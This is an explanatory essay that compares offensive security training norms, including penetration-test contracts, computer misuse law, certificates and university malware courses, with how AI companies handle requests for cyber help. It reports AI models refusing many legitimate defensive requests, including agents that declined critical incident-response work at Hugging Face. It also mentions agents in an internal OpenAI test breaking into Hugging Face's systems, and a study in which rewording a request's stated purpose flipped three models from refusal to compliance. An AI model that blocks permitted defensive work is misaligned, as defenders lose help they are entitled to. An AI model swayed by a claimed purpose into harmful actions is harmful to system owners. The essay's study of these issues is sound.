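# Offensive security training norms as a guide to AI cyber assistance

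## Why compare AI cyber assistance with security training?

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to make them safer. Practitioners search for weaknesses, write code that exploits them and break into networks with the owners' permission, ideally before a criminal does. They need the same techniques criminals use, so the profession has had to decide which techniques to teach, whom to teach them to, and when to publish working attack code. Universities, certification bodies, competition organisers and individual researchers have been making these decisions for decades.

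AI companies have to decide in advance how their models will respond to people who want help breaking into a system or finding out whether someone else could. Older institutions that teach offensive security have worked out answers to much the same problem, which might guide AI companies. The main reason to doubt that these answers will carry over is that a course builds skill slowly, while a model can supply finished work.

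### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that someone can use to break its security, such as a login page that accepts an empty password. CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the handling of such flaws, lists programming errors, design decisions and configuration as causes in *Vulnerability*. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its owner did not allow, such as a script that gets past that login page and copies the customer records behind it. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit written to show that the vulnerability is real. In this example, it would log in with the empty password and do nothing more.

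An analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit for the same flaw can differ greatly in what they give an attacker. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a set of 430 security tasks for testing AI models, describes a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. An analysis of the flaw explains that one function handles errors badly and can write data outside the memory set aside for it. A proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, which gives an attacker nothing further. A published exploit opens a command line on somebody else's server. Public collections of attack code use the labels "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a file marked "proof of concept" may be either.

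A penetration test is an attack on a system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A hospital might hire a firm to try to reach its patient records. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the exercise to a health check at the doctor's and specifies that testers work "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A red team imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences, for example by trying to reach a bank's payment system unnoticed. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its glossary entry *red team* that the group should also demonstrate what works for the defenders, known as the blue team.

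In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), players attack or defend systems built for the purpose. A beginner might have to find a line of text hidden in a deliberately faulty website. Disclosure means telling others about a vulnerability. Security people disagree about how to do it, and CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists philosophies that range from telling nobody to immediately publishing everything, including a proof of concept. CERT/CC prefers coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and they agree on a publication date, so that a fix can be released first.

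The remaining terms come up mostly in discussions of AI. Dual use means useful for both attack and defence. For example, a scan that finds security holes helps both those who want to fix them and those who want to exploit them. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request or a separate filter blocks it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, also counted as refusals advice to consult a professional and answers too generic to act on. A classifier is an AI filter that labels requests or answers and can block them, for example by stopping a request for ransomware. An agent is an AI system that runs tools and takes many steps with little human direction. An agent asked to check a program may read the code, run it, test its guesses and write up what it found.

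Uplift is how much better a person's results are with AI than without it, so it depends on what the person could already do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this in a draft scale for rating ways to get around its safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. A model that finds it today gives none, because every scanner already detects it.

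### Why defenders learn to attack

The argument for teaching attacks is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs embarrassed the English lock trade by picking some of its most trusted locks, and people worried that discussing weak locks openly would teach burglars. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (Hobbs and Dodd, 1853) argued that burglars knew a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it, so silence protected only the makers of bad locks. It said that honest owners needed the facts to buy better locks, and that exposure would push inventors to improve them. It compared this with recent reports on how London dairymen watered down their milk, which taught the dairymen nothing new but led their customers to look more carefully.

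Computer security had the same argument in the 1990s. Farmer and Venema (1993) published a paper on improving a site's security by breaking into it, and explained the thinking behind SATAN, a tool they were building to scan networks for weaknesses. Critics correctly objected that intruders could use such a tool too, but their objection did not prevail. According to *Guest Editors' Introduction* (Arce and McGraw, 2004), by 2004 every system administrator scanned networks as a regular part of the job, and those who did not use such tools risked being fired.

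Attack knowledge has since become part of an ordinary computer science education. CS2023, a model curriculum for computer science degrees, covers system vulnerabilities and lists "adversarial thinking", the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would, as one of seven ideas that run through all of security. A speaker at the CAE Community, a network of US colleges that teach cybersecurity, went further and argued that studying people who attack computers is central to the field, because it would not exist without them. But the speaker also complained that nobody had defined very well what students should be able to do after this training.

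### One request, several possible askers

Defenders who use attackers' methods also ask the same questions as attackers. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a developer who wants to repair a program or from someone who wants to break into it. A student might also type it for homework, and the code may not belong to the person who calls it "my code".

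Asking people why they want help reveals little about their intent, since a criminal can claim to be a tester. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* how easily a stated purpose sways a model. They wrote two requests that differed only in their introductory words. Both asked for the same actions in a company's cloud storage: collect files that probably contain passwords, then clear the logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other.

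The opposite mistake, refusing legitimate requests, harms defenders. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 requests that students had sent to AI models during a US college competition in which they defended live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12% of them, and 30% of those containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload". Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists. In tests that Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026, five of seven closed models (available only through their developers) refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rarely refused any request.

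Such refusals have already hampered defensive work. Saebo and colleagues recount that during an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading AI agents to help with the response, the agents refused some of the critical work, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

### The comparison, and the main doubt

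A lecturer cannot read a student's intentions any better than an AI company can read a user's. Institutions offer security training anyway, relying on things they can observe or arrange, such as a signed contract, an isolated laboratory or a professional record. Anthropic uses similar criteria. It writes that penetration testing and exploit development belong to the daily work of security professionals, and that what separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The older norms are worth taking seriously as a guide to AI because they come from people who had to teach despite the same uncertainty.

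But those norms grew up around human learning, which is slow, and that slowness provided some of the protection. Hobbs needed sixteen days to open his most famous target, a lock made by the firm of Bramah. In a reply printed in a later edition of the lock treatise, a defender of the firm mentions a man who kept another Bramah lock for twelve months, spent his evenings making instruments for it, and never got it open. Knowing that a lock has been picked does not give anyone the skill to pick it. A security course also takes months, many students never become good at writing exploits, and the teacher has time to notice a student who asks odd questions.

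Someone using a model can skip all of this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. They were still engineers, and only controlled studies of uplift could show how much the model helped, but they obtained an exploit without having the skill to write it. The model's abilities also improved quickly. An earlier Claude model had produced two working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment. By June, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model could turn a newly announced vulnerability into an exploit in hours,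 where the work had taken weeks. Anthropic has since described a successor, Claude Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

This also weakens the old argument for openness. Hobbs and Dodd could say that burglars already knew. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unreported for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers have now fixed it. One can't defend sharing a flaw like that by saying that criminals already know about it.

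Security has absorbed powerful tools before, so the doubt is not decisive. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people feared, but defenders now depend on them. The team expects language models to end up helping defenders more than attackers too, after a transition in which attackers may do better. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a skilled person still has to turn the crash a fuzzer produces into an attack, and a model can do that part as well.

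### Five things an institution can control

An institution can adjust roughly five things when it decides how to give people help with attack skills, whether it runs a course or an AI model.

Content is what the institution teaches, publishes or supplies, from an explanation of a flaw to a finished exploit. Linder and colleagues illustrate the range with a request that grows in three steps: scan this code for vulnerabilities, write an exploit for any you find, then find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them. How close content is to a working attack matters in practice. Saebo and colleagues had three experts grade proofs of concept by how much work remained before a real attack. An AI model built exploits for 26 of 27 vulnerabilities when given a proof of concept from the most dangerous grade, and for 15 without one. However, the experts gave identical grades in only about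 half of their paired judgements, so any rule based on content will be open to dispute.

The person is whoever receives the help, as far as the institution can establish their identity, record and occupation. The NCSC, for example, approves the companies that test British government systems. Several AI companies now offer verified access, in which their models refuse fewer requests from users whose identity and work the companies have checked.

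Authorization is permission to test a named system, given by someone entitled to give it. It is separate from a person's credentials, though the two are easily confused. A beginner needs no credentials to attack his own laptop, but even an expert with twenty years' experience has no right to attack a hospital that never hired her.

The place is where someone practises the skill, which may be a closed laboratory, a competition server or a live network. A mistake in a laboratory harms nobody outside it. An AI company can choose the place when it runs an agent on its own machines, but users can copy code from a chat window and run it anywhere.

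Accountability afterwards is the institution's ability to trace misuse and act on it. A student who attacks a stranger's network may have to answer to a university and perhaps a court. Anthropic generally requires users in its verified access programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home can do so without leaving its developer any record.

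## What makes a penetration test permissible?

The owner's permission separates a penetration test from a break-in, but that permission needs to be specific. Testers hired by a hospital, for example, need to know which machines they may attack, how far they may go, and what to do with any patient records they come across.

### From contract to report

NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115 (2008), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before anyone touches the systems, the client and the testers write the rules of engagement, which the guide defines as the "detailed guidelines and constraints" for carrying out the test. Government agencies have made this routine. The US General Services Administration, for example, has its own template for the rules in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022).

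The template in SP 800-115 has fields for the target systems, the schedule, the testers' names and the equipment they will use. The client also states whether testers may install or change files, and what should happen to those files afterwards. The details vary greatly between jobs, and a test might cover anything from a mobile phone to an aircraft carrier, according to CREST guidance reported by CIO Influence. CREST is a professional body that accredits testing companies and certifies individual testers.

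At a minimum, the leader of the test team and a senior manager of the client, such as its chief information officer, should sign the rules for the test. A junior administrator can't authorize an attack on the payroll system. Even the chief information officer may not have enough authority. If a hospital rents servers from a cloud company and shares a network with a university, its managers can't consent on behalf of either, so the testers need to find out who controls each system before they start.

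Some clients keep the test secret from their staff to see how they react to an attack. SP 800-115 permits this if upper management knows and approves. It also describes how some organisations, as a precaution, appoint a trusted third party who can check whether an alarm comes from the test before anyone responds.

The rules of engagement should also include criteria for stopping the test. Testers might have to stop if a server becomes unstable, or if they find signs that a real intruder has already broken in. Under the template, the rules also list whom to call and how to restart the test. Testers should also stop at the edge of the scope. If a hospital's system connects to a supplier's network, they should report the connection and ask before following it.

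Written rules can't cover everything. The target list may include a server that turns out to control medical equipment, and attacking it could hurt somebody even though the contract permits the attack. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) therefore requires testers to uphold "the intention of the Code as well as the letter".

A successful test exposes real data, so the rules of engagement should specify how testers collect, store, send and destroy it. In the hospital, opening one record might be enough to prove that an attacker could read them all, in which case the testers would have no reason to copy the rest.

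Testers usually keep logs and brief the client's managers during the test, then write a final report that describes each vulnerability, rates the risk and recommends a fix. The client then decides which vulnerabilities to repair, if any. Because the report could help someone break into the client's systems, testers normally owe the client confidentiality. An earlier edition of CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2022) lists client interests, responsible reporting and sanctions among its main headings.

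### The arrests in Iowa

In September 2019 two penetration testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, broke into the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The state's court system, the Iowa Judicial Branch, had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire, under a contract that covered buildings as well as computers. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the client had authorized physical tests at five locations. According to Briefly's summary of a later news report, the rules of engagement explicitly allowed lock-picking as long as the testers did no significant damage.

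Kennedy recounts in *A Message of Support* that once inside, the men set off the alarm on purpose to see how quickly the police would come, and waited. Six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go, according to a press release about their later lawsuit, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, had them arrested. Leonard objected that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no right to let anyone break into it. The men spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools.

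Their client, the Judicial Branch, acknowledged that it had hired Coalfire to try to reach court records, but said it had not intended or expected anyone to force their way into a building. Coalfire replied in a statement, which Hanson (2019) published, that the contract was for comprehensive security testing and that criminals use every technique they can, "fair or foul".

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributed the case to miscommunication between local police and the Judicial Branch. Goodin's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (2026) reports that the two men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. They settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest.

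De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. It suggests that the county did not want to defend the arrest in front of a jury, but it did not decide whether a state court system can authorize a break-in at a county-owned building. The testers had a signed contract and a real client who could be reached by phone, which is more proof than most people could offer an AI model, and they still went to jail. Getting the county's signature or telling the sheriff beforehand would probably have prevented the arrest.

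### Access without permission

Most penetration tests happen over a network, where laws on computer misuse matter more than laws on burglary. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Among other things, it prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", a phrase it does not define, or by exceeding the access one has. The Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database did not break the Act, because the sergeant was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. For a tester, too, the scope of the permission matters more than good intentions, so permission to attack a hospital's website doesn't extend to its payroll server.

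Requiring the owner's permission is hard on researchers who look for flaws without a contract. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge them if they act in good faith. This means a researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Finding a flaw and then demanding money from the owner does not count as good faith.

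This policy offers only modest protection, because the department can withdraw it and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It would not have helped the Coalfire testers, who faced charges under state law. New state AI laws may not provide that protection either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on frontier AI and found that none of them legally protects AI-assisted security research.

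Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. It treats access as unauthorized unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from someone who is. A sound contract gives a penetration tester this consent, but a researcher who tests a suspected flaw in a stranger's website does not have it. The Act contains no defence for good faith.

### Supplying the tools

Giving someone else the means to attack a computer can also be illegal. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires members to criminalize making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, if the supplier intends someone to use it for one. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise between covering only tools with no legitimate use, which would have made prosecution very hard, and covering every tool a criminal might use. The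 article does not create liability for tools meant for authorized testing or protection.

The treaty lets members opt out of part of this article, and the United States did so for programs designed mainly to damage data or disrupt systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no general ban on making or possessing attack tools, but a supplier who knowingly helps with a particular crime can still face charges for aiding it or for conspiracy.

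Section 3A of the British Act goes further than the treaty. It covers anyone who makes or supplies an "article" intending it for use in a computer crime, and also anyone who supplies one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The second offence doesn't require the supplier to want a crime, and the article need not be designed mainly for crime. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, which would include code written by an AI model.

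Read literally, this could worry anyone who distributes a popular scanning tool, since some of its users are bound to be criminals. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which decides whether to prosecute in England and Wales, reduces the risk. Under it, prosecutors should consider whether the tool is widely available through legitimate channels and widely used for legitimate purposes, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. For example, they should ask whether the supplier sent it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Publishing an exploit for everyone therefore carries more legal risk than sharing it with known colleagues, though neither is automatically a crime.

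### Reform in Britain

Security companies and researchers have campaigned for years for a defence in the British Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. In May 2026 the government said it would update the Act through a new National Security Bill (UK Government, 2026, *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes*).

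The details disappointed the people who had asked for the defence. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article in The Record, cites sources who had heard the plans and said the defence would cover only scanning systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not confirm that it was real. System owners often want such proof before they act, so they might ignore the researcher's report. The defence would also be open only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, a professional body. About 300 people have this accreditation, or 0.4% of the industry's workforce.

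The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The concern is fair, but the industry points out that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States are all less restrictive, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, objected to making protection depend on professional status, which she said would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

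Accredited researchers would have to do the tests themselves, not direct others to do them. Nobody has explained how this would apply to a researcher who has an AI agent run the tests. Computer Weekly quoted Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 as saying that defenders now need to run automated scans and large-scale vulnerability research "at machine speed". A rule written for people testing by hand would be poorly suited to that work.

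The reform was not yet law in the summer of 2026. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* described the National Security Bill as forthcoming. The Bill is also meant to create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict suspected hackers before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in July a senior official at the National Crime Agency expected these orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Britain had a change in government that summer, so the timetable and contents could change.

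### What a certificate proves

If the law protects only accredited people, it matters what accreditation shows. Some AI companies also accept professional certificates as evidence when a user applies for verified access, but most of these certificates mainly show skill.

Candidates for the OSCP, a well-known qualification from the training company OffSec, get almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines on a private network, and then another day to write a report on how they did it. The exam is demanding, and someone who passes can certainly attack a computer. The GPEN, from the certification body GIAC, uses questions and practical tasks to test a broader body of knowledge, including how to plan and scope a test. Both organisations have rules of conduct and can punish people who break them, but neither exam includes a background check.

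CREST puts more weight on conduct. It has separate codes for companies, individual testers and exam candidates, and it can sanction those who break them. However, CREST's *Code of Ethics* (2022) does not cover companies that are not members, and people who sign a code may still break it. NCC Group (2021), a large British security firm, accepted CREST's finding that a small number of its staff had breached the code and a non-disclosure agreement between about 2012 and 2014. The investigation found no evidence that any NCC candidates had gained an unfair advantage in a CREST exam, but it came years after the breaches.

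The NCSC's CHECK scheme for testing government systems comes closest to vouching for a tester's background. Its testers need recognised qualifications and security clearance, for which officials check things like criminal records and finances. Few private employers could run such checks, and an AI company with customers worldwide would find it even harder.

Even clearance is a judgement about a person's past. In December 2025 two Americans, a former incident response manager and a former ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks of their own. They had the kind of professional record that is supposed to reassure anyone running a background check. A client who hires a tester with a good certificate still writes a scope, sets dates and asks for logs, because the certificate doesn't show what the tester now intends to do.

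## How do security courses decide what to teach and to whom?

Most students have no professional record to check, so a university usually knows less about a student than a client knows about a penetration tester. Security courses that teach attacks therefore rely mainly on controlling where students practise and teaching them the law.

### The virus course at Calgary

In 2003 the University of Calgary in Canada announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware. Malware is malicious software, such as viruses, which copy themselves into other programs, and worms, which spread by themselves across networks. Universities in the United States and Europe already taught the subject, but ITBusiness.ca reported that Calgary's students would create malware as coursework in a controlled laboratory. The university expected sixteen students, according to IT World Canada.

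The antivirus industry was furious about the University of Calgary's virus-writing course. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that everybody in the field thought it "an appalling idea". There were already 80,000 viruses, and he did not want universities to risk letting out more. A network of antivirus companies said that nobody has to write a new virus to learn how to prevent one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) called the course an extreme case of "barking up the very wrong tree". Some companies said they would not hire anyone who had taken it, according to a newsletter item, *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003).

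John Aycock, the professor in charge, believed that people who want to stop viruses need to be able to write one. This answered the industry's second objection, that the exercise was useless, but neither side had much evidence at the time. *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) describes a later experiment, from 2010, in which Mink and Greifeneder taught one group of students through attacks and another through defence, then tested both. The group that learned attacks understood security better. That supports teaching attacks in general, though it doesn't show that students need to write viruses.

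Calgary refused to drop the course. When it began teaching students to write spam and spyware in 2005, people in the industry were more receptive. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the chief executive of the security company SurfControl as saying he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how spam and spyware work.

George Ledin, a computer scientist at Sonoma State University in California, also wanted students to write viruses and worms, and compared this to a surgeon's clinical experience. He taught a malware course in spring 2007. Schneier (2007), in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, reports that no new malware escaped, but also that no student wrote a virus for a class project, so the course was a poor test of the practice that had alarmed Calgary's critics. *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008), a Virus Bulletin article by people who themselves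 taught students about malware, looks back on the dispute.

### How attack courses became ordinary

*Is Teaching Hacking in Academia Ethical?*, by Gröbert, Kornau and Pimenidis, describes two German university courses built around attacks, one that began at RWTH Aachen in 2004 and another that began at Ruhr University Bochum in 2007. Aachen's students practised on a network of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and earned extra marks for elegant or unusual solutions. Once a year they also tried to fool a real person by pretending to be the course's teacher. The organisers chose someone tolerant whom they knew well, and always held a debriefing afterwards.

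In a course at Bochum, teams wrote software and then attacked each other's work. In one version of the course, students played members of invented crime syndicates and wrote worms for Windows. This gave the class a reason to discuss how real syndicates make money and whether the exercise was ethical.

Gröbert and colleagues argue that attacking is the only practical way to learn whether a real system is secure. A mathematical proof of security depends on assumptions about the hardware and users, any of which may be false, whereas a successful attack proves that the system is insecure. They also think that attacking teaches students to look for unconventional solutions, because an attacker can choose any route into a system while a defender has to close them all.

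They admit that students could abuse the material and that nobody can quantify the benefits or the harm. Their reason for trusting students is weaker. They cite a theory of moral development in which about a quarter of people eventually reason from justice and social utility, not just from obedience to the law. They say students are intellectually better off than average, so most should soon reach that stage with some guidance. But clever people commit crimes too, and the theory doesn't predict what a particular student will do with a worm.

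American community colleges had fewer problems. Sam Bowne started an ethical hacking course at City College of San Francisco that 80 students signed up for and 40 passed. The Register's *Teaching hacking helps students, professors say* quotes Bowne as saying there were "no real problems", but he also said his students were in their thirties and forties, had children, and wanted to get better at their jobs. Leon Johnson of the University of Texas at San Antonio expected more trouble at universities, where younger students might care more about satisfying their curiosity than about staying within the law.

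Calgary had limited such exercises to final-year students working in a locked room, but by the 2020s even beginners were doing them. Hynninen's *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education* describes a basic security course that ran four times between 2019 and 2023 for computing students with little or no experience. The students cracked passwords, built a fake login page to collect other people's credentials, and in the last weeks created ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

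Some teachers still object. Ramezanifarkhani (2023), in *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students*, points out that many of these students may never want such skills. In a published debate, *Ethical hacking courses fail to provide practical information to security professionals*, James Madison University professor Ken Bahn said that security staff already know enough to wreck their employers' networks, so nobody should teach them hacking without substantial ethics training. Ralph Echemendia, a trainer, replied that companies need staff who can think like attackers, and that no automated tool can replace them.

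A common reply to the critics is that hackers will exist whatever universities do. *The Ethics of Hacking* (Radziwill, Romano and colleagues, 2015) argues that if schools don't teach hacking, every hacker will be self-taught and will probably pay less attention to ethics. This is a good reason to teach people who would have learned anyway, but a weaker reason to make hacking compulsory for students who would otherwise never have tried it, which is closer to Ramezanifarkhani's concern.

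### What the standards require

Curriculum standards leave most decisions about what to teach, and to whom, to the lecturer. Under CS2023, the model computer science curriculum, a student can learn how a flaw arises without ever exploiting one. The professional societies ACM and IEEE helped write a separate guide for security degrees, Cybersecurity Curricula 2017. Its essential topics include security testing and reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program works without its original code).

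The US National Security Agency (NSA) recognises some universities as Centers of Academic Excellence in Cyber Operations. Their programmes must teach reverse engineering, vulnerabilities, and law and ethics. Offensive cyber operations are an optional topic, even though the NSA itself breaks into foreign networks. Students need to be able to take malware apart, but neither the NSA nor the two ACM and IEEE guides require them to write a new virus.

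Professional certificates focus on attacks. The syllabus for Certified Ethical Hacker, from the training company EC-Council, follows the steps of an attack, from gathering information about a target to breaking in and hiding the traces. It also covers malware, attacks on websites, and tricking people into giving away access.

### Locked rooms and signed promises

Calgary's virus laboratory had unusually thorough safeguards, some of them borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Aycock and Barker, 2004, *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*). The room had no network connection to the outside, and cameras recorded who came and went. Students entered one at a time with their own key cards and left their phones behind a line of bright tape on the floor. Aycock deliberately did the same in front of them. Any malware they wrote had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from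 running on machines outside the laboratory or after December 2003. At the end of the course, staff wiped the disks.

Before they could enter the room, students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics, with a practising lawyer and an ethics expert as guest speakers. They also signed an agreement drawn up by the university's lawyers. Anyone who didn't want to sign could move to another computer science course without penalty.

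Students worked in pairs, and both partners had to enter their passwords to log in to a machine. Each was responsible for whatever the pair did, so a student who wanted to misuse the laboratory would have had to persuade a partner first. Aycock and Barker included such social measures because locks and cameras can't stop someone from writing a virus at home. They had not tested how well these measures worked and left that for future work. An AI company could copy the agreement and perhaps the lessons, but it can't pair every user with a partner.

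Few universities would put this much effort into an ordinary module. Even ethics teaching has often been minimal. *Course Material Selection Rubric for Creating Network Security Courses* (2009) cites a 2005 finding by Logan and Clarkson that most universities did not require computing students to take an ethics course and instead covered the subject briefly in another class. In its last year, Hynninen's course added short questions about the legal and illegal uses of each tool.

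Some teachers let students work on real systems. *Using Real-world Bug Bounty Programs in Secure Coding Course* (2024) describes a course built around bug bounties, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their products. The company's permission makes the exercise acceptable, as it does for a penetration test, and students have to stay within the scope the company sets. However, this work needs detailed technical knowledge that one course usually can't provide.

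Courses also limit who can enrol, mostly by what students have already studied. Calgary accepted only its own fourth-year computer science students, according to eSecurity Planet's *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate*. A rule like this selects for ability and patience and gives the department a few years to get to know its students, but it doesn't test their honesty. EC-Council requires candidates under 18 to provide a parent's written consent and a letter from their college, and all candidates promise not to use their skills illegally.

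The US government's CyberCorps scholarships pay for a security degree, and in return the graduate must work for a government body for as long as the scholarship lasted. The scheme exists to fill government jobs, but it also steers people with attack skills towards employers who check their backgrounds and supervise their work.

### Do students misuse what they learn?

Much of the evidence consists of stories about individual students. Radziwill and colleagues collected several, including a Purdue student who hacked to change his own grades and a Georgia Tech student who put an insult in a rival university's football calendar. Another student, at Western University in Canada, was caught in 2014 after hacking into the national tax agency. His lawyer said he had broken into his school board's computers at 14, so he can't have learned to hack at university. In the Georgia Tech case, nobody reported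 whether the student had learned in class or as a hobby. These stories show that some students break into computers, but they don't show that courses make it more common.

Hynninen read 110 reflections that students wrote at the end of the course. Of these, 82 described defensive skills or knowledge and 54 described offensive ones, with some covering both. Only four described a practical hacking skill in a way that left the student's ethical position unclear. Alashwali surveyed 39 women at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia after they had demonstrated attacks in small groups. Most said they did not intend to misuse what they had learned, mainly for religious and ethical reasons. These results are mildly reassuring, but Hynninen's students were writing for course credit, which gave them a reason to sound responsible, and Alashwali's students could easily claim good intentions in a survey.

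Zouheir Trabelsi and colleagues at United Arab Emirates University had students carry out attacks in an isolated laboratory, then surveyed them and examined logs of malicious activity on the university's ordinary network. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) covered attacks that misdirect traffic on a local network by sending false address information to other computers. Each time students practised these attacks in the laboratory, their laptops sent considerably more malicious messages on the university network.

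Trabelsi and Ibrahim's similar 2013 study, *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum*, covered three denial-of-service attacks, which overload a computer or network until it stops working. According to Alashwali's summary, 85% of the students said the exercises helped them understand the theory, and 86% strongly recommended them to others. But about 85% also said they had tried the attack outside the isolated laboratory. The university's intrusion detection system recorded considerably more such attacks each semester after students learned the technique.

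This is much better evidence than a story about one student, because the logs don't depend on what students choose to admit. The increase repeatedly followed the classes, which suggests that the exercises contributed to it. An isolated laboratory apparently kept the exercise from spreading but did not stop students from repeating it elsewhere.

However, Trabelsi and Ibrahim had no comparison group of similar students who had learned only defence or had not taken the course, so they can't tell how many of the attacks the exercises caused. Curious students might have tried something similar after only reading about it. The survey figure is also hard to interpret, because "outside the laboratory" could mean a student's own two laptops at home, which would be harmless and perhaps even good practice. The logs do show attacks on a network that belonged to the university, but they don't show whether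 students meant harm or kept carrying out attacks after graduation.

In *Ethical Hacking in Information Security Curricula* (2016), which draws on the same kind of logs and surveys, Trabelsi recommends teaching both attack and defence despite finding a potentially high risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour. Trabelsi, Parambil and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching DNS Spoofing Attack Using a Hands-on Cybersecurity Approach*, again found that an attack exercise improved students' performance and raised ethical problems. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how much harm the misuse does, which neither the logs nor the surveys measure.

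### Pike's case for better company

If students take their skills out of the laboratory, a course has to influence how they behave when no teacher is present. Pike (2013), in *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, thought that lectures on ethics were not enough to do this. Teachers normally tell students when they may share code or use someone else's system, so students get little practice deciding for themselves. Pike also worried about the students' own futures. An earlier study had found that hackers, including criminal ones, knew how badly a conviction would disrupt their lives, while college students did not.

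In spring 2013, Pike interviewed 206 people who worked in information security, without a fixed questionnaire, at three conferences in the southwestern United States. All 206 said universities should teach ethical hacking. He then asked what would help students keep to ethical guidelines, grouped the answers, and examined any suggestion made by at least a quarter of the interviewees.

Four suggestions passed, each with support from at least 80 people: social groups, competitions, recognition, and continued development of skills. Social groups came up most often. Pike explains why they matter by citing research on how people adopt the standards of their groups. A student whose friends think it shameful to break into a stranger's server is less likely to do it, while a criminal group can make the same act seem justified. He therefore wanted universities to set up student groups that respect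 the law, ideally with links to professional associations and the police.

The other suggestions support this one. Competitions introduce students to professionals and show them the career they could lose. Recognition matters because hackers want others to admire their skill, and a student who can't earn admiration legally may seek it illegally. Students also need tasks that get harder as they improve, or they may look for a challenge on someone else's network. Fewer interviewees proposed internships, visits to professional meetings, and contact with police who investigate computer crime.

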